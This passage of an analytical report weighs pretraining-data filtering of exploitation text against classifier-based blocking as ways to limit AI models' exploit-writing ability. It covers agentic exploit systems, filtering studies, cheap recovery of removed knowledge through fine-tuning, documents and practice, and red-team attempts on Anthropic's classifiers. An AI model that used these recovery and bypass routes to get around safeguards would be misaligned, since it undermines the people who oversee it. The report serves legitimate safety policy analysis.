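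Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal depends more on memorising simple patterns, while remote code execution depends more on combining several steps. If so, it is odd that training on examples improved the model's results on remote code execution but worsened them on path traversal. The model may have learned from the added reasoning how to approach a complicated problem, rather than facts about exploitation. The test can't settle this. It also can't show how well the model would have handled a long task, because the model couldn't try anything out.

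In August 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss on hacking-competition challenges, rather than written exploits, to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. Even after this practice, the model was weaker at cyber tasks than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released that April. The result is now mainly of historical interest because both models are far behind current systems. The challenges also cover much more than exploit development.

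*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate knowledge from long-task ability. It describes a system, built around open-weight models, that splits exploitation into understanding the flaw, finding primitives, and combining them into an exploit. At each stage, the system gives its agents expert-written advice about that stage only. Several agents try different routes at once and share what they learn.

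The staged system solved 157 ExploitGym tasks with GLM-5.3, while the same model in Claude Code, a general coding tool, solved 130. With the older GLM-5.2, the totals were 79 and 39. The team's experts chose which tasks the staged system attempted, 485 with GLM-5.3 and 225 with GLM-5.2, while the Claude Code results cover 869. The success rates are therefore not comparable, but the staged system solved more tasks despite attempting fewer. It also had eight hours per task, while Claude Code had six.

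The team then removed one part of the system at a time and ran each version with GLM-5.3 on the same 40 tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 30 | – |
| Without expert knowledge | 24 | 85% |
| Without stages | 24 | 66% |
| Without parallel attempts | 18 | 62% |
| Without shared memory | 28 | 22% |

Removing the agents' ability to try several routes at once hurt performance twice as much as removing the expert knowledge. Without that knowledge, the agents still solved 24 of the 40 tasks, down from 30, but spent much more, mostly on approaches that failed. This fits the idea that knowledge of exploitation saves a lot of searching but that a capable agent can often do without it. With only 40 tasks, the drop could be partly chance.

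"Without expert knowledge" here means that GLM-5.3 wasn't given the extra advice. The model had already been through cyber training, and its training data presumably included plenty of writing on offensive security, so the experiment doesn't show how a model that knew nothing about exploitation would do. Wang, Guo and colleagues think that weaker models may already have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it at the right moment. On that view, the advice worked partly as a reminder.

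Structure helped with more than exploitation. On 40 flaws in web applications, the team compared the system with OpenCode, the ordinary agent software it runs on, using GLM-5.2 and the same time limit for both. When the agents already had information about the flaw, OpenCode solved 35 and the system solved all 40. When they had to find the flaw first, OpenCode solved 26 and the system solved 39. The first comparison left room for a gain of only five, so the larger gain in the second doesn't show that structure helps more with finding flaws. But planning and keeping track of failed ideas are useful beyond exploit writing, and filtering out exploit write-ups wouldn't remove those skills.

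### New exploits from known parts

An exploit can be new because it is the first for a particular flaw, because it combines known techniques in a new order, or because it uses a technique that nobody has thought of before. There is good evidence that models can produce the first two kinds. Heelan's agents exploited an unpublished flaw, and Mythos Preview carried out a plan that had apparently never appeared in print. The evidence that models can invent techniques is much weaker, and the closest example is probably GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest QuickJS task.

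This matters for filtering because a new exploit can depend entirely on known techniques. Someone who has read about return-oriented programming can build a chain for a program that no one has attacked before. Without that reading, they would first have to invent the technique, which took human specialists about ten years. So an original exploit from a model trained on the offensive literature doesn't show that the model could have written it without that literature.

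A model's use of a famous technique doesn't show that it needed the literature. A student who remembers the quadratic formula will use it even if they could have derived it, and a model that remembers how to bypass control-flow integrity (CFI) likewise has no reason to work it out again. Transcripts show how a model solved the problem with the knowledge it had, but they provide very little evidence of what it would have done without that knowledge.

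A model might also discover a technique by trial and error during training and then use it fluently in a test. In a transcript, this would look the same as recalling the technique from a paper. Bugcrowd builds reinforcement-learning tasks for AI companies, including some in which a model has to build primitives and take control of a program. It says it already works with some of the leading labs but doesn't name its customers, so outsiders can't tell which models have trained on these tasks.

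Defences newer than a model's training data offer a partial test of whether it recalls techniques or works them out. The training data can't include a detailed account of how to get round such a defence, so a model that defeats one must have worked out something for itself. It could still use a general strategy from older papers, such as looking for code that the defence doesn't cover. A model that had never read those papers would have to think of that strategy too.

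## What filtering exploitation text could remove, and what it would cost

A developer who wanted to train a model that has never read about exploitation would have to find that material among trillions of words and decide what to do with similar text. The table sorts the main sources by how a filter might treat them. No standard classification exists, so this one is a judgement based on what exploit writers need to know.

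| Source | What it teaches about exploitation | What a model would lose without it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit write-ups | Named tricks and how to combine them | Some knowledge of how operating systems work | Remove |
| Solutions to hacking competitions | Worked examples, often with the reasoning | Some examples of debugging and program analysis | Remove |
| Archives of exploits | Finished code for known flaws | Little that helps with ordinary programming | Remove |
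| Papers on defences | What each defence stops, and so how the attack works | Knowledge needed to build defences | Divide passage by passage |
| Discussions of patches | Where a flaw was and how serious it might be | Examples that help with discovery | Mostly keep |
| Regression tests | Inputs that once triggered a flaw | Examples of how to test software | Mostly keep |
| Documentation for allocators, compilers and kernels | How programs arrange memory and call functions | Low-level programming | Keep |

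Write-ups, competition solutions and exploit archives should be the easiest to find, because people usually publish them in known places and in recognisable forms. They probably also contain most of the named tricks, such as heap grooming. Competition solutions may matter more than their length suggests, because they usually explain how the author got from the flaw to control of the program, while an archived exploit can be bare code.

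A regression test is an input that developers keep after fixing a flaw to check that it doesn't come back. For a memory flaw, this input is often a PoC. A model mostly learns from these tests how to reach and trigger flaws, so removing them would probably harm discovery more than exploitation. Exploit writers can still use them, as SHRIKE did with PHP's tests. Discussions of patches can also help with both exploitation and discovery. They reveal where a flaw was, but they also provide the exposure to past vulnerabilities that Votipka considers essential for finding new ones.

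Papers on defences are harder to divide, because the same sentence often explains both the defence and the attack.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes an attempt to sort security text sentence by sentence. The method separates hands-on offensive sentences from conceptual or defensive ones, scores new sentences by which group they resemble, and puts a marker in front of the offensive ones instead of deleting them. The keywords for hands-on text include "shellcode" and "gadget", which fit exploitation well, but also "fuzz" and the names of two popular fuzzers. Developers use fuzzers to find bugs in their own software, so a filter built on this list would remove some of the text that teaches discovery.

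### How much text is involved

No published study seems to measure how much exploitation text a pretraining dataset contains. The closest figures cover security text more broadly. *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025), which describes a small language model for cybersecurity, lists about 98 million tokens of code and text in its security dialogue category. That figure can't serve as an estimate of exploitation text because the category isn't limited to exploits and leaves out write-ups published elsewhere.

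It does give a sense of scale. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The same amount of security dialogue would make up about 0.0004% of Beam's data. Even if the offensive literature were a hundred times larger, deleting all of it would remove only about 0.04% of the data.

The larger loss would be the harmless text that the filter removed by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one document in 10,000 is mainly about exploitation, and that a filter catches all of these but also flags 1% of everything else. It would remove about 100 harmless documents for each exploit document. Many of the harmless ones would be bug reports, guides to debugging memory errors and arguments between kernel developers, because these most resemble exploit text.

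### What filtering did in other subjects

The evidence that filtering works comes mostly from biology and medicine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. The filter approved any document with fewer than two of those terms. More than 91% of the pretraining data passed this way, and a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, could review the rest.

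The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which made up 8.42% of the main pretraining data. A milder version used the classifier only in a final training stage on higher-quality text. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the strongest filter slightly lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while the milder one barely changed them.

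A developer can accept losing 8% of documents if most of them cover a subject that few users need. The same approach would do far more harm if used to filter exploitation text, because the key terms would include "heap", "pointer" and "overflow". Any document with two of those words would need a second look, including much of the text that teaches people to program in C.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suits mixed texts better. In one version, the model could read the medical words in a passage but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those words, so the model couldn't read them either. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering produced the 7,000-fold penalty in computing power, while document filtering produced only about a 30-fold penalty.

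The loss also appeared when the models had to answer questions. The filtered models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Their free-form answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as those of an unfiltered model.

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for filtering frontier models. But the 7,000-fold figure measures only how well a model predicts text. A model that has never seen a drug's side effects described can't work them out by reasoning, whereas one that has never seen an exploit technique might still work it out by inspecting the program's memory.

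### The report that narrow filtering does little

Anthropic had less encouraging results with filtering information about chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explained on X why it had decided against using filtering as a defence. Removing only very specific information had a fairly small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei expected that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also thought filtering would become less reliable as models got better at doing their own research with tools.

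This first source of the claim is informal. Wei gave no scores and didn't describe the filters or say whether the researchers replaced the deleted text with harmless text on related subjects. Wei also left open whether the balance would differ for other kinds of misuse.

Anthropic did publish one experiment with figures. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without it. The filter cut accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

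(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

The drop of 2.9 percentage points is a third in relative terms but fairly small in absolute terms. The unfiltered model had very little knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a strong model. There was no significant loss on code, but the experiment measured only how well the models predicted code, not whether they could write it.

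Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier doesn't always make a better filter. Their most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on documents that a language model had written for the test. But when they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that the real documents were too different from the artificial ones.

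These results are consistent if a filter's effect depends on how much it removes. O'Brien and colleagues removed a broad range of biology text and got a strong effect, while Anthropic's narrow filters got a weak one. For exploitation, a filter that removed only write-ups, competition solutions and archives would be narrow. A broad one would have to include much of the documentation on memory and compilers, which a coding model needs. The analogy is imperfect because the named tricks may be concentrated in fewer kinds of text than knowledge about weapons is. But it makes it seem less likely that a filter could substantially weaken exploitation skill without much harm to general coding.

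### Getting the knowledge back from text

A filter's effect on an open-weight model lasts only until someone trains the missing knowledge back in. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps.

An attacker could afford to overcome even this protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost around $50. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

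Maiwald and colleagues also measured recovery directly, in models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They pretrained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. As with language models, the filter had a larger effect on larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

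The cost of recovery rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, a model a hundred times larger would cost about $8,000 to restore. This is a long extrapolation from proteins to exploits, but a serious attacker could afford even several times that amount.

Finding suitable training text is an obstacle in biology, where some of the most dangerous information is hard to obtain. It would hardly be an obstacle in exploitation, because people publish exploit write-ups and archives openly. Anyone who wanted to train a model on the documents a developer had filtered out could still find them.

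Someone could also skip fine-tuning and give the model a document containing the filtered information, which worked on the models in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues found no defence that withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. A short handbook might restore many of the named tricks, much as the expert advice in DoGNAVY-Exploit helped GLM-5.3.

A document might not be enough. Answering a question from a supplied passage is much easier than writing an exploit, which can require applying an idea correctly over hundreds of steps in a program the document doesn't cover. A model that had only just read about heap grooming might use it clumsily, as a beginner would.

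### Getting the skill back through practice

A model could overcome that clumsiness by practising, which none of the filtering experiments in other subjects tested. An agent that guesses wrong about a program's memory finds out in seconds and can easily try again, whereas a biologist who guesses wrong about a virus may wait weeks for a laboratory result.

If each attempt has an independent chance p of hitting on a missing trick, the chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is:

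1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. Reinforcement learning would then make the model more likely to use the successful approach again, so it wouldn't have to keep rediscovering it.

AI companies already train models on this scale. Reflection AI reports that Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of reinforcement learning, and that its abilities were still improving when training ended. The tasks included software engineering and command-line use. A trick that occurred in one in a million attempts would have appeared about 100 times, though the model would have learned it only if the task rewarded it.

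Practice can't reward an idea that the model never tries. The model may try an idea like return-oriented programming, which took specialists ten years, so rarely that it wouldn't find it in any realistic amount of practice. But partial feedback helps. A training task could reward each new primitive separately, much as ExploitBench grades them, so that the model would need to discover only one small step at a time.

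*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cyber tasks, gives two reasons not to assume that exploitation ability would come back easily. After training for coding, some models did clearly better at hacking competitions and others did much worse. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning an open model on examples of exploitation only raised the share of ExploitBench's abilities it could demonstrate from 12.96% to 19.05%. In the two cases described in detail, the model gained ways to read and write memory inside V8's sandbox but never escaped it.

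The fine-tuned model's small gain suggests that examples alone are a slow way to learn the later stages of an exploit. That makes it harder for an attacker to restore the skill by fine-tuning on an archive, but deleting the archive might also remove little of the skill. The gain doesn't show how fast a filtered model would recover, because the fine-tuned model had presumably been trained on plenty of offensive security literature already.

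Some findings from other subjects should therefore hold for exploitation, but others may not. Filtering would probably make a model worse at recalling named exploitation techniques, and the effect would probably be greater in larger models. Giving the model relevant documents should undo some of this effect, as in biology. But if a model resists fine-tuning on exploitation text, that is little evidence that it would also resist learning exploitation through practice. Filtering could also harm a model's ability to predict exploit write-ups much more than its ability to write exploits.

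### The closest existing tests

Nobody seems to have published results from training a model without exploitation text and then testing it on both exploitation and vulnerability discovery. The filters that AI companies have described publicly tend to target weapons. For example, OpenAI said the filter for its open-weight model targeted hazardous biology in particular and reused a filter from GPT-4o (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

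Beam may be the closest example of this filtering among large models. In November 2026, Reflection AI wrote that it curates training data to exclude exploit collections, malware source code and practical guidance for attackers. The company then tested Beam on 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Irregular, allowing up to 1,000 commands for each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models compared, but failed the single expert one.

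If Beam was trained without the most obvious offensive texts, this suggests that a model can do a good deal of routine exploitation without them. Reflection AI describes pretraining filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for particular harms to future models. It may have excluded exploits only from later training, or meant only that it didn't deliberately add collections of them. In either case, Beam could have been trained on many exploit write-ups from ordinary web pages.

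The test also can't isolate the effect of whatever Reflection AI removed. The company didn't train an unfiltered copy of Beam for comparison. It trained the model to refuse some cyber requests, which could have lowered the score. And the challenges mix discovery and exploitation with cryptography, websites and malware.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, ran a cleaner experiment on much smaller models. They trained models on web text, general scientific papers and ordinary code, and left out papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. They did the same with virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At 800 million parameters, filtering barely affected how well the models predicted the kinds of text they were meant to keep. They did about as well as an unfiltered model given 99% as much training.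 As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subjects by more, while the reduction on the rest stayed small.

This is good evidence that a developer can train a small model that lacks knowledge of academic security research, with little other loss. It is weaker evidence about exploits, because the removed papers covered much more than exploitation and the public code that stayed in presumably included some working exploits. Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text, so we don't know whether any of them became worse at finding or exploiting flaws. They warn that clean separation may be impossible when two abilities overlap substantially, and that nobody knows how later training would affect the separation.

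Their filter missed many documents on the subjects it was meant to remove when only half of the training data had labels. The filtered models predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model with 85% of the training, so the filter achieved very little. This is a warning for exploitation text, which would be harder to label than virology papers because so much of it appears in documents about other subjects.

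### What defenders would lose

A filter that left coding ability intact could still make a model worse at finding vulnerabilities, if Epoch AI is right that writing exploits helped Mythos Preview avoid false alarms. Cloudflare, which protects websites, and the maintainers of curl both remarked on how few false alarms there were, although four of the model's five reports on curl were wrong.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was probably better at finding vulnerabilities mainly because it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws matter most. If that is right, a filter that removed exploitation skill could also remove much of that advantage.

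Filtering exploitation text probably wouldn't remove all of a model's protection against false alarms, because a proof of concept (PoC) is often enough to confirm a flaw. A model that could write PoCs but not exploits would keep much of that protection, though it would do worse with flaws that don't cause a crash, such as some in V8's compiler.

Such a model would lose more of its ability to judge how serious a flaw is. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. A crash can't show whether flaws can be combined in this way. Ranking flaws is valuable because organisations have far more of them than they have time to fix, with about 48,000 published in 2025 alone.

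Exploit writing helps defenders check and rank flaws, but otherwise it mostly helps attackers. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added around 240 flaws to its list of those attackers are known to have used, while about 4,000 received the highest severity rating. Some of the other critical flaws must have been hard to exploit or not worth the trouble, but a shortage of skilled labour probably protected many of them. Models that write exploits cheaply would remove that protection.

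Many devices receive patches late or never, which makes this worse. An old flaw on such a device becomes much more dangerous when a model can turn a patch into an exploit for about $2,000, work that used to need a specialist.

So the trade looks favourable if filtering keeps exploits from attackers, which also depends on what other developers do. Anyone can already download GLM-5.3, which has compromised complete versions of Firefox. If one company filtered its next model, attackers could keep using GLM-5.3, while defenders who relied on the filtered model would be worse at ranking the flaws in their own software. Filtering would make more sense if most developers of the strongest open models did it, or if the filtered model were much more capable than the unfiltered ones attackers could get.

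### Blocking exploits instead

With Opus 5, Anthropic tries to get a similar tradeoff without changing the model's knowledge. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model. The two results together determine whether to block the exchange. These classifiers closely resemble the ones on Fable 5. The main difference is that Opus 5's classifiers let every user look for vulnerabilities in source code.

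They still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. This makes sense for commercial products but less for open-source software such as curl or the Linux kernel, whose source code attackers can also read.

The system card doesn't list exploit writing among the blocked activities. But the classifiers are presumably meant to block it, because Anthropic tests whether they stop attacks that exploit real flaws in programs such as OpenSSL and nginx. Anthropic therefore decides what to block partly by whether the work is discovery or exploitation, and partly by whether it involves source code or compiled programs.

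In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker very rarely succeeded, even though it could send up to 400 requests per task and get feedback on what the classifiers had blocked. One outside company completed a single task in about 100 hours, with prompts it didn't expect to work elsewhere, and two others completed none. These are good results, although determined attackers will spend far more than 100 hours.

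An advantage of classifiers over filtering is that a company can turn them off for particular users. Anthropic exempts approved defenders who hunt for bugs or verify vulnerabilities, and business customers can apply to use the model for testing their own networks. These users can still have the model write an exploit to confirm a flaw. Ordinary programmers may not be able to, because a classifier could interrupt the model when it starts writing one. The method that Roland and colleagues propose would also allow two levels of access, because it trains knowledge of each subject into a removable part of the model. Anthropic reports that reteaching a removed subject with a small amount of data was about as hard as reteaching a filtered one.

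But an attacker who jailbreaks or steals the model would still get the whole skill, and classifiers can't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them. Filtering could help most with open-weight models, but anyone can retrain those on the public write-ups that the filter removed.
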